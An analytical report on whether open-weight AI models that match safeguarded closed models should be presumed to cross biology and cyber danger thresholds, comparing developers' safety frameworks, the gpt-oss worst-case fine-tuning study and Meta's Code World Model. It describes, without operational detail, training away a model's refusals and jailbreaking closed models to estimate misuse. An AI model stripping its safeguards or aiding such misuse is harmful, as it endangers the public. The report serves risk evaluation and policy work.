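Steven Adler formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025), written a week after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, he argued that a freely downloadable equivalent was on its way. He began with the precedent of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched it with a model that anyone could download.

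That match didn't worry Adler much in itself, because o1's new strength was general reasoning. But in May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with biological weapons. Adler saw no secret technique behind Opus 4. Companies were improving their models with more data and chips, and others could do the same, so he expected a few developers to catch up within months and considerably more after that.

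He did not expect all of them to copy Anthropic's precautions. No American law required companies to test for dangerous abilities, and a company that delayed a launch to test more carefully risked falling behind a less careful rival. A model like DeepSeek's would combine three risks: anyone could download it, nobody could enforce safeguards on it, and its developer would be outside American jurisdiction.

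Adler acknowledged weaknesses in his argument. Companies keep models to themselves for different lengths of time before announcing them, which makes the real lag hard to measure. Anthropic might also be wrong about Opus 4, in which case a model that matched it would not be very risky. Few people want to attack others with biological weapons, and laboratory materials might be harder to get than he assumed. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to be wrong and took no comfort in the possibility, but he offered no new measurement to show that it was right. He also sometimes went further than Anthropic had, writing that the company had "concluded that extreme harms are possible" when it had said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

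Adler's forecast of fast followers has held up well for general ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. But his forecast was about the industry, and he did not propose a rule for classifying individual models. He wanted governments to require testing, perhaps with a minimum testing period for leading models, to show which ones were strong enough to need safeguards. Such tests would have little purpose if equal general scores were enough to show this.

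An open model can lack safeguards and equal a leading closed model in reasoning without being good at dangerous biology. Adler describes Anthropic's test of one such model, DeepSeek's early 2025 model. Anthropic's leaders called it the most concerning model they had tested because it had few or no guardrails against sensitive questions about biological weapons, but it was not highly capable in that area.

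### A lower bar for open weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case for extra caution. It argues that an open-weight model should count as over a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The evaluator Concordia AI and Z.ai, a company that itself publishes open weights, jointly issued the framework as recommendations for models near the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models of the day.

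They compare two different measurements. For a closed model, a developer can assess the product as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, the developer has to assess the most that a well-funded user could get out of the weights, including by training them further. The ability of the model as released is therefore only a starting point. In the earlier notation, if a closed model crosses at *T*, an open-weight model crosses at

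*T* − *k*,

where *k* is some positive amount. Tse and colleagues don't use these symbols or say how large *k* should be.

If *k* is 2 on the imaginary scale with a threshold of 10, an open-weight model's threshold is 8. An open-weight model with an ability of 8.5 has then crossed its threshold, though a closed model with the same ability has not. This strengthens the case for a presumption, because an open-weight model could have crossed even if the closed model it equals never did. But failing to rule out a crossing still doesn't show that one happened. If the tests show only that the open-weight model's ability is between 7 and 11, it could be below 8.

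The size of *k* also depends on how the company tested the closed model. Anthropic tested versions of Claude Opus 4 that it had not trained to refuse, so a comparison with those scores needs no correction for refusals. The comparison must still account for the ability that further training could add and the lack of monitoring and account bans after release.

Tse and colleagues name four dimensions for deciding how low the bar should be.

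| Dimension | What it covers | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it in any setting, and the developer can't enforce limits |
| Threat source | The people, errors and model behaviours that could cause harm | Every kind of user gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible, especially those that remove a bottleneck | The worst modified version counts, as well as the released one |
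| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from harm, for example through screening of DNA orders | Defenders also get the model and can build their own protections with it |

The threat source category has four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI company. These groups can't be assessed separately, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The largest models are still expensive to run and retrain, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

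A model crosses the threshold when the environment, the threat sources and its capability together create more risk than society's resilience can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge these dimensions together, without a separate test for each. The same model could therefore be over the threshold one year and below it a few years later, after defences have improved. This makes sense as an account of risk, but it leaves developers so much discretion that two careful ones could reach opposite answers about the same model.

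The answer puts a model into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with basic safety practices and documentation, if the risk stays broadly acceptable even when others modify the model to cause harm. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage access, for example by admitting vetted researchers first or by offering the model through its own service while it evaluates whether to release the weights. The framework's example of staged access is Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights. A model is in the red zone if it crosses a red line, which is an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer then suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, only hosting sites, users and the rest of society can still respond.

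Matching the closed frontier does not put an open-weight model into any of these zones. Tse and colleagues ask for standardised evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance for releases at that level. They reserve the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring for releases that go beyond the closed frontier, and accept lighter measures for models well below it. They also want developers of frontier open-weight models to simulate malicious retraining before release. A model that equals a leading closed one could pass the evaluations and the simulated retraining and end up in the green zone.

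They also partly accept the rival view that only added risk matters. They consider an open-weight model's added risk minimal if its abilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. This would excuse a model that equals an earlier open-weight release, but hardly one that equals a safeguarded closed model, whose dangerous abilities aren't easy to get. Because small increases in risk can add up over many releases, they want developers to review periodically whether the bar is still in the right place.

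The framework therefore supports a lower threshold and closer examination, but not a finding that equal models have crossed. Z.ai's participation adds some credibility, because a stricter bar could delay the company's own releases. But the framework is voluntary, and without a value for *k*, outsiders can't check whether Z.ai has applied it strictly.

### One company's precaution and another company's model

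A developer in Beijing could object that Anthropic's decision to protect its next leading model reflects the company's own caution and isn't evidence about a model someone else trained. Anthropic made the decision before it had the final test results, and it was free to be as careful as it liked.

The test results behind Anthropic's ASL-3 decision should count, even though the decision itself shouldn't. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's reason at the time, which was the improvement in the model's relevant knowledge and abilities. If an open-weight model did as well as Claude Opus 4 in the planning trial and the specialists' sessions, its results would be just as worrying even if Anthropic had never announced ASL-3. OpenAI came to a similar doubt about its own model using largely different tests, so the worry is less likely to have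 been peculiar to one company. The two assessments were not fully independent, though, because both companies consulted SecureBio.

In the calculation above, parity counts as evidence because of the gap between 0.8 and 0.05. If the objection were completely right, there would be no gap, because the open-weight model would be equally likely to have crossed whether or not the reference model had. That is hard to believe of two models that do equally well on the same demanding tests of dangerous biology, though easier to believe of two that merely have the same total on an index of coding and general knowledge. Anthropic's different verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which it launched together, also depended on the relevant tests.

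The objection is therefore strongest against comparisons that rely on general scores, especially when the open-weight developer chose its training data differently. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which removing hazardous material before training greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, although OpenAI's filtering did not work well for gpt-oss. A developer that has filtered its data successfully can rebut the presumption with low scores on the biology tests, even if its model writes code well. It would need to run those tests with search tools attached, because a user could give the model the papers that were filtered out.

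## The case that one developer's threshold does not transfer

Each developer writes its danger thresholds for its own models. The same model can be over OpenAI's threshold and below Google's, and an open-weight model with the same abilities would be too. Critics of the presumption that thresholds transfer conclude that one company's label is poor evidence about another company's model.

### Three biology thresholds compared

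The table compares the thresholds at which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for strong protections against biological misuse. The wording comes from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Threshold | Whose abilities the model raises | For what harm | Against what baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The policy names none; Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against the tools of 2023 |
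| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | The tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Added expected harm "at severe scale" from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI's and Google's baselines are closer than they look, because ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. Anthropic's 2023 baseline is more demanding because people could already use GPT-4. The same model therefore adds less over Anthropic's baseline than over OpenAI's.

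The difference in the third column matters more. OpenAI asks only whether the help is meaningful. Google asks how much harm would follow from it, which also depends on how many people try and how many of them succeed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three groups attempt an attack each year, that a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that a successful attack kills 2,000 people. The added expected harm is

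3 × (0.003 − 0.001) × 2,000 = 12 deaths a year.

Tripling a group's chances could well count as meaningful help under OpenAI's definition. Google's policy gives no number for harm at severe scale, so it is unclear whether 12 expected deaths a year would qualify. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it uses this definition to choose which dangers to track and doesn't calculate expected deaths for each model.

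A finding that an open-weight model crosses the threshold would also lead to different decisions at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI must put strong safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High. Google must find the remaining risk acceptable, but it can forgo its recommended security for the weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

### Why outsiders cannot repeat the verdict

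To find out whether its model would count as High or CB-1, an open-weight developer would need the tests behind those labels. Some companies describe their tests at length. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, reported in high detail, and rates the detail for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate. It lists no such evaluations for DeepSeek R1.

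However, a description of a test is not enough to rerun it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main biology tests and finds that several are each held by a single company. Nobody outside Anthropic can replicate its trials with people, and OpenAI has not published its method for testing whether a model can operate biology tools. The best shared measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems that SecureBio helped create. All three companies use it, and by April 2026 the best models scored about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. An outsider can use this test to compare two models, but none of the three companies bases its decisions on it alone.

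An outsider who had every score would still have to weigh them as the company does. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then reaches a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence and can ask for deeper research before it decides. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It also acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

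It is also unclear whether the thresholds are in the right place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers on how well they show that each threshold, paired with its safeguards, keeps risk within their stated limits. None did so fully. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, OpenAI scored 25%, and six of the 12 scored 10% or less. Anyone who applies one of these thresholds to another developer's model is therefore using a threshold that the original developer has not fully justified.

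Under OpenAI's own rules, an earlier assessment of a model may no longer apply if the company decides to publish the model's weights. Its testers should then also fine-tune the model, as a hostile user might. This supports the objection, since even an identical model may need a new assessment when only the form of release changes. But it doesn't help a developer who hopes for a milder verdict, because the new tests could find more danger than the old ones did.

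### Policies change between models

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revisions changed only procedures, but others changed what counts as crossing a threshold, including the upper biology threshold. In April 2026, that threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that many models already gave such help if the wording was read literally. Anthropic rejected that reading because it missed the risk the policy was about, and declared Opus 4.7 below the threshold. In May, it rewrote the threshold to focus on whether a model could replace rare experts. An open-weight model equal to Opus 4.7 could therefore have been above the old threshold, read literally, and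 below the new one without any change to its weights.

Google's policy sets alert thresholds slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for chemical and biological risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the company could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that the model had not.

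Google thus had the same doubt about Deep Think that Anthropic had about Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI had about ChatGPT agent, but it concluded that Deep Think was not over its critical level. Anyone who had presumed that an equally capable open-weight model was over that level would then have had to drop the presumption. Presumptions are meant to yield to new evidence, so this does not show that presuming was wrong. But anyone who borrows a presumption from another company depends on that company to do the follow-up work and publish the result.

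Google also changed its criteria. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) "sharpened" its definitions of the critical levels, and its assessments, which had mostly measured ability, began to estimate additional real-world harm more directly. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out two months later, did not reach the biology alert under the new rules, although the older model had reached it under the old ones. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the older model on LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, and showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm, so a model can now be above one of Google's biology thresholds and below another.

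### Similar models, different verdicts

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Google placed its model below the critical level for biology. Anthropic continued to treat its model as over the lower threshold, and OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High three months earlier. The pattern continued in 2026. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, report that Google also placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, while OpenAI kept the High label for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8. (They also write that Gemini 3 Pro reached the biology alert. Google's own report shows that the alert it reached was for cyber offence.)

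The testers' findings about the two models differed less than the developers' classifications of them. Google's outside testers thought Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users but offered minimal and sometimes negative value to less trained ones. OpenAI's experts had come to a similar view of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI nevertheless treated its model as High capability, while Google found that its model had not reached the critical level.

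On paper, Google and OpenAI both safeguard a model if they cannot rule out that it has crossed a threshold, so a different approach to uncertainty does not explain the different labels. Either the two companies were assessing different things, as the table of thresholds suggests, or ChatGPT agent was more useful to a novice, perhaps because of its browser and research routine. The published results don't show which explanation is right. The practical difference is also smaller than the labels imply, because Google kept precautionary biology safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro.

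Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese research institute, drew its lines differently. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. None of the models it tested crossed a red line, but in biology and chemistry it could not rule out that most of them were past the yellow line. When the lab published these results in July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each put only one model under their stronger biology protections. These results don't contradict each other, because an early-warning line is supposed to catch more models than a threshold for full safeguards. But an open-weight model could be past the Shanghai yellow line simply by being as good as most of its contemporaries, so it would be misleading to report only that it had "crossed a biology risk line".

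### The cyber case

In hacking, whether an open-weight model crosses a danger threshold can depend entirely on which closed model it matches. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of relevant security flaws. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Google has one critical level, which depends on added expected harm at severe scale.

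Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Until February 2026, it listed advanced cyber attacks in its policy as a possible danger, but said the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category when it rewrote the policy that month, as Anterola and colleagues point out, and did not restore it in the July version.

The effect is visible in the same researchers' main test of cyber ability, in which an AI agent has to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. The results below are for a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

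| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full takeovers | Developer's cyber label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | None available |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | High |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | None available |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | None available |

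An open-weight model that averages 11 steps and never completes a takeover would match both GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. By the three-step argument, the match with GPT-5.3 Codex would make it High, but the match with Claude Opus 4.5 would give it no cyber label. A model that completes four takeovers in ten attempts would do better than GPT-5.5 and worse than Mythos Preview, and only the comparison with GPT-5.5, the weaker model, would produce a label.

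Anterola and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which came out within weeks of each other. They describe GPT-5.5 as a case in which a threshold worked as intended, because OpenAI set a condition in advance, the model met it, and new safeguards followed. But GPT-5.5 was not the first OpenAI model to get the High cyber label. OpenAI first applied it in February 2026 to GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. There was the same kind of doubt about the first High label in biology. Later labels had more evidence behind them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol at High after testing.

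Google worked with outside experts to study more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years, estimate what each stage had cost the attackers, and assess how far AI could reduce that cost. It then gave Gemini 3 Pro two sets of hard hacking challenges. The model solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the older set but completed none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. It reached the alert threshold but, in Google's judgement, not the critical level. Anterola and colleagues note that the same ability can meet OpenAI's definition of High without meeting Google's.

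Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still puts strong cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2. The missing threshold does not mean Anthropic has judged its models harmless, so comparing an open-weight model with a Claude model cannot settle whether the open-weight model crosses a cyber danger threshold.

### An attempt at a common floor

Anterola and colleagues propose fixing this mismatch with a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it. Any company could still adopt a stricter threshold.

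For misuse, their common unit is expected harm. They divide a danger into routes of attack, such as phishing or ransomware. For each route they multiply the number of attempts a year (*N*) by the probability of success (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*), once with AI and once without. The harm that AI adds is the sum of the differences:

added harm = Σ (*N*·*P*·*h* with AI − *N*·*P*·*h* without AI).

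A further factor adjusts the result for the form of release. The next step is to find a test whose scores track one of these quantities, preferably *P*, and to set the floor at a score on that test. An auditor could then check any company's model against that floor, however the company's policy is worded.

In cyber offence this works reasonably well. The floor is any full takeover of the simulated network within 100 million tokens. No model had achieved this before 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered the floor. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion of harm a year. They stress that this figure rests on their assumptions and leaves out AI's help to defenders, and they don't base the floor on it.

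The statistics of the floor need more work. To keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, the rule requires that the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate lie above zero. With the method they name, the Clopper–Pearson interval, this is true after a single success. One takeover in ten attempts gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%, so one lucky run is enough after all. The opposite error is more likely. A model with a true success rate of 20% fails ten times in a row with probability

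0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

So if a model were as capable as GPT-5.5 appeared to be, testers would wrongly conclude about one time in nine that it could not take over the network. Performance on the range also rose by up to 59% when the token budget increased from 10 million to 100 million, and it showed no sign of levelling off. Someone who has downloaded a model can use as many tokens in an attack as they can afford.

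In biology, Anterola and colleagues found that the three companies' lower thresholds are worded similarly. All three fit the same scenario, in which a person with basic scientific training uses published methods to attack civilians with a known agent. They could not turn this agreement into a usable floor, mainly because they lacked a test that leaves room for higher scores, has been validated by other groups, and covers the whole path from idea to attack. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two conditions but covers only part of the path. Models have already reached the ceiling on the long written questions about biological threats that OpenAI uses. Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering the path, but no one else can repeat them.

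The baseline is just as hard to establish. Crime surveys, breach reports and lists of known software flaws show roughly how often cyber attacks happen and succeed. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so experts have to estimate *N*, *P* and *h*, and nobody can check the estimates against real events. Experts could still estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, but no one has published such estimates in a form that several companies accept.

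Anterola and colleagues can only describe what a floor would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at the stages that are hardest for physical and practical reasons, and a simulation would combine the estimates and their uncertainty. A model would cross the floor if it multiplied the chance of success by more than a figure fixed in advance. They suggest a factor of two as an example, borrowed from one of Anthropic's trials. Whether a model exceeds that factor can depend on the trial. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 in that one, which scored laboratory protocols, but 2.53 in the planning trial that Anthropic used for its ASL-3 decision, so it would exceed a factor of two only in the planning trial.

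Their floor, which is meant for mass-casualty attacks, would also be well above the threshold in California's SB 53. That law on catastrophic AI risks applies when a single incident causes more than 50 deaths. An open-weight model below such a floor could still contribute to harm that the law covers.

### What the shared wording does to the objection

If all three companies are worried about the same kind of person building the same kind of weapon, a Chinese open-weight developer can't dismiss their thresholds as the private concerns of American firms. A model that could help a science graduate get most of the way to building a known biological weapon would be a problem under any of the three policies.

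Anterola and colleagues themselves put little weight on this agreement. They call it "only textual", and add that Anthropic regards its lower threshold as poorly worded and will probably revise it. The second reason is weak because the remarks they quote about a literal reading and a coming revision concern the upper threshold, which Anthropic rewrote in May 2026. The lower threshold had the same wording in July as in April. The first reason is better. The policies agree on who the dangerous user is and roughly on the weapon, but Google's threshold depends on how much harm would result, while the other two depend mainly on how much help the model gives.

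The objection therefore holds against copying a label from one company's model to another's, since Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro shows that a leading model can be over the lower biology threshold at one company and under it at another. The objection is much weaker against comparing the test results behind the labels. Those results are relevant to all three thresholds, even if the companies might disagree about whether a given result was bad enough to cross one.

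The objection is stronger at the upper biology level. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that can help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, and also models that can carry out the whole production process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. Anthropic's covers models that can replace scarce specialists, and Google publishes no upper biology level. If an open-weight model matched a closed model that had reached this level under one developer's policy, it would be hard to tell how another developer's policy would classify it.

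In cyber offence, the objection is strongest when the reference model is a Claude model, since there is no threshold to transfer. It is weaker when the reference model comes from OpenAI, because outsiders can run an open-weight model on a standard test range and compare the results. But a developer who can choose the reference model can pick one without a label. A presumption can work in cyber offence only if the threshold is specified first and applied to every model, regardless of who trained it.

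## The case that only the added risk of a release counts

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that could help a novice with dangerous biology, but anyone can already download several others that give the same help. Withholding the new model would not take the old ones away. Supporters of the marginal-risk view therefore judge a release by what it would let people do that they could not do before. If it would add very little, they see little reason to hold the model back, however capable it is.

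Under the marginal-risk view, matching a model that people can already download counts in favour of a release, whereas under the presumption, matching a safeguarded closed model counts against it.

OpenAI and Meta have used this argument when publishing weights. OpenAI's researchers call the added risk "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities compared with existing technology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues gave differential harm more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little about misuse of gpt-oss after releasing the weights.

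### The gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues asked how gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, compares in capability with existing models, whether it advances what those models can do in biology and hacking, and how much someone could improve it after release. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. An attacker can train the refusals away, so those rates are a poor guide to the worst that could happen.

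The researchers therefore acted as the attacker. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then used further training and a web browser to make one version as capable as they could in biology, and they made another as capable as they could in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not publish either version.

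Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most that an attacker could get out of a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The table gives the scores they report on OpenAI's four biology tests, in per cent.

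| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss, biology version | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | o3 | Experts' mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on know-how | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 | 63 for a strong expert, 80 for the experts' most common answers |
| Long questions on the stages of a biological threat | 0 (refused) | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 | About 20 |
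| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 | 42 for the median expert |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 for a strong expert |

The largest change was on the long questions, and it came mostly from removing the refusals. On errors in published protocols, a version with a browser and no refusals scored 25.6. Extra biology training, partly aimed at that weakness, raised the score only to 28.2. The biology-trained version was clearly better than the other open-weight models at troubleshooting, but on the other three tests at least one of them scored close to it or slightly higher.

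gpt-oss scored far below o3 on both protocol tests and about the same on the rest. The two models are so close on hands-on know-how that OpenAI's documents rank them differently. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists o3 as the best performer.

SecureBio ran further tests, in which gpt-oss looked stronger. The biology version scored 53.6% on human pathogens and 48.8% on molecular biology, against 49.0% and 47.5% for o3. On questions that only a few specialists could answer, o3 scored 54.8% and gpt-oss 47.9%. Wallace and colleagues describe the two models as similar on average across SecureBio's tests, which is a weaker claim than their headline finding that gpt-oss falls short of o3. SecureBio's testers also tested the model by hand and, according to OpenAI, found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

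In hacking, the extra training achieved little. The hacking version came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level challenges, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools or abandoning a promising approach too early, not from gaps in security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the hacking version would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably could not.

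OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or hacking, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, because on most tests at least one existing open-weight model already came near the biology version's score. Wallace and colleagues were a little more cautious and thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was available.

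Releases by two other companies made the added risk of releasing gpt-oss look smaller while OpenAI was still assessing it, even though the model's abilities had not changed. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the biology version of gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with the biology version.

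OpenAI's answer is more credible because the scores probably overstate the gap between gpt-oss and the models already available. The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser but tested the three rival models without either, though attackers could improve those models too.

### What the comparison with o3 can show

The claim that gpt-oss was below High relies heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had not labelled o3 High and gpt-oss generally scored lower, so by this reasoning gpt-oss should not be High either. This is the three-step argument in reverse, and it also depends on how certain the reference model's classification is. OpenAI had described its models before ChatGPT agent as "on the cusp" of High, and Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that a fully elicited o3 was over the threshold.

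METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. METR (2025) described o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the experts' marks on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published protocols, so METR thought that test might determine whether OpenAI called a model High.

ChatGPT agent and the biology version of gpt-oss passed and failed the same marks. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High only 19 days before it released gpt-oss, so the published marks can't explain why only ChatGPT agent got the label. The size of the shortfall may be part of the explanation, since gpt-oss was 11 points behind o3 on published protocols. Another part may be ChatGPT agent's skill at researching a question across many sources, which these tests hardly measure.

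METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. One outside reviewer suggested dropping the published-protocol test because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it provided a safety signal that the other tests did not. Without it, the newly built troubleshooting test would have been the main published evidence showing gpt-oss below expert level.

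METR's review was also narrow, since it was done under a nondisclosure agreement and did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including most of the urgent ones. OpenAI's threat model left out actors with more resources than it assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result. The company might mean no harm, but anyone could then download a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested.

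The study gives good evidence that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than the open-weight models of August 2025. It gives weaker evidence that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, because o3 may have been over that threshold itself.

### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) relies more fully on added risk. Code World Model is an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, built for writing and reasoning about code. Meta compared it only with other open-weight models: Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. It concluded that the model posed no frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem", and gave this as its reason for publishing the weights.

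The table shows some of the results next to those of gpt-oss-120b, which had by now become part of the baseline.

| Test | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 40.7% | 22% |
| Human pathogens | 31.2% | 48.1% | 31% |
| Molecular biology | 32.7% | 47.4% | 33% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 25.0% | Not given |
| Professional hacking challenges solved | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | Not given |
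| Practice machines fully taken over | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not given |

This is a strong argument about added risk. Code World Model trailed gpt-oss-120b by about 15 points on each of the first three tests, so its scores could be off by several points without changing the conclusion. Open-weight models newer than these three were also available by the date of the report, 11 May 2026, so the comparison is stricter than the argument requires.

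In the same table, Code World Model did about as well as human experts on three sets of practical biology questions, which would worry someone asking how dangerous the model is in itself. That result did not affect Meta's conclusion, because at least one open-weight model already did much better.

Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not train its model, Code World Model, for misuse as part of its evaluation. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it planned to explore such training in later evaluations. The assumption is doubtful for open weights, since one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for everyone else. The omission matters less here than it would for a model near the frontier, because further training could also raise the scores of the other three models. It would matter if Code World Model were unusually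 easy to improve, and Meta's tests can't show whether it is.

Models with equal scores can also differ in how much hardware they need. Code World Model has about a fifteenth as many parameters as Qwen3-Coder, and gpt-oss-120b can run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If an older model with the same ability needs many machines, a small new one gives that ability to people who could not run the older one. Wallace and colleagues say the factors they did not measure include how easy a model is to run and to train further.

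### Matching an open model and matching a guarded one

The marginal argument works only if the comparison model is really available to attackers. Anyone could download Kimi K2, but Claude Opus 4 was available only behind ASL-3 protections. An open-weight model that matches Opus 4, when no earlier open-weight model does, gives attackers capabilities that Anthropic had been trying to keep from them. Its developer can't call the release harmless just because an equally capable model already exists.

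The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, says open weights could give dangerous weapons-related abilities to people who can neither build an advanced model nor jailbreak a closed one. It also says the weights are easy to pass on, in original or improved form.

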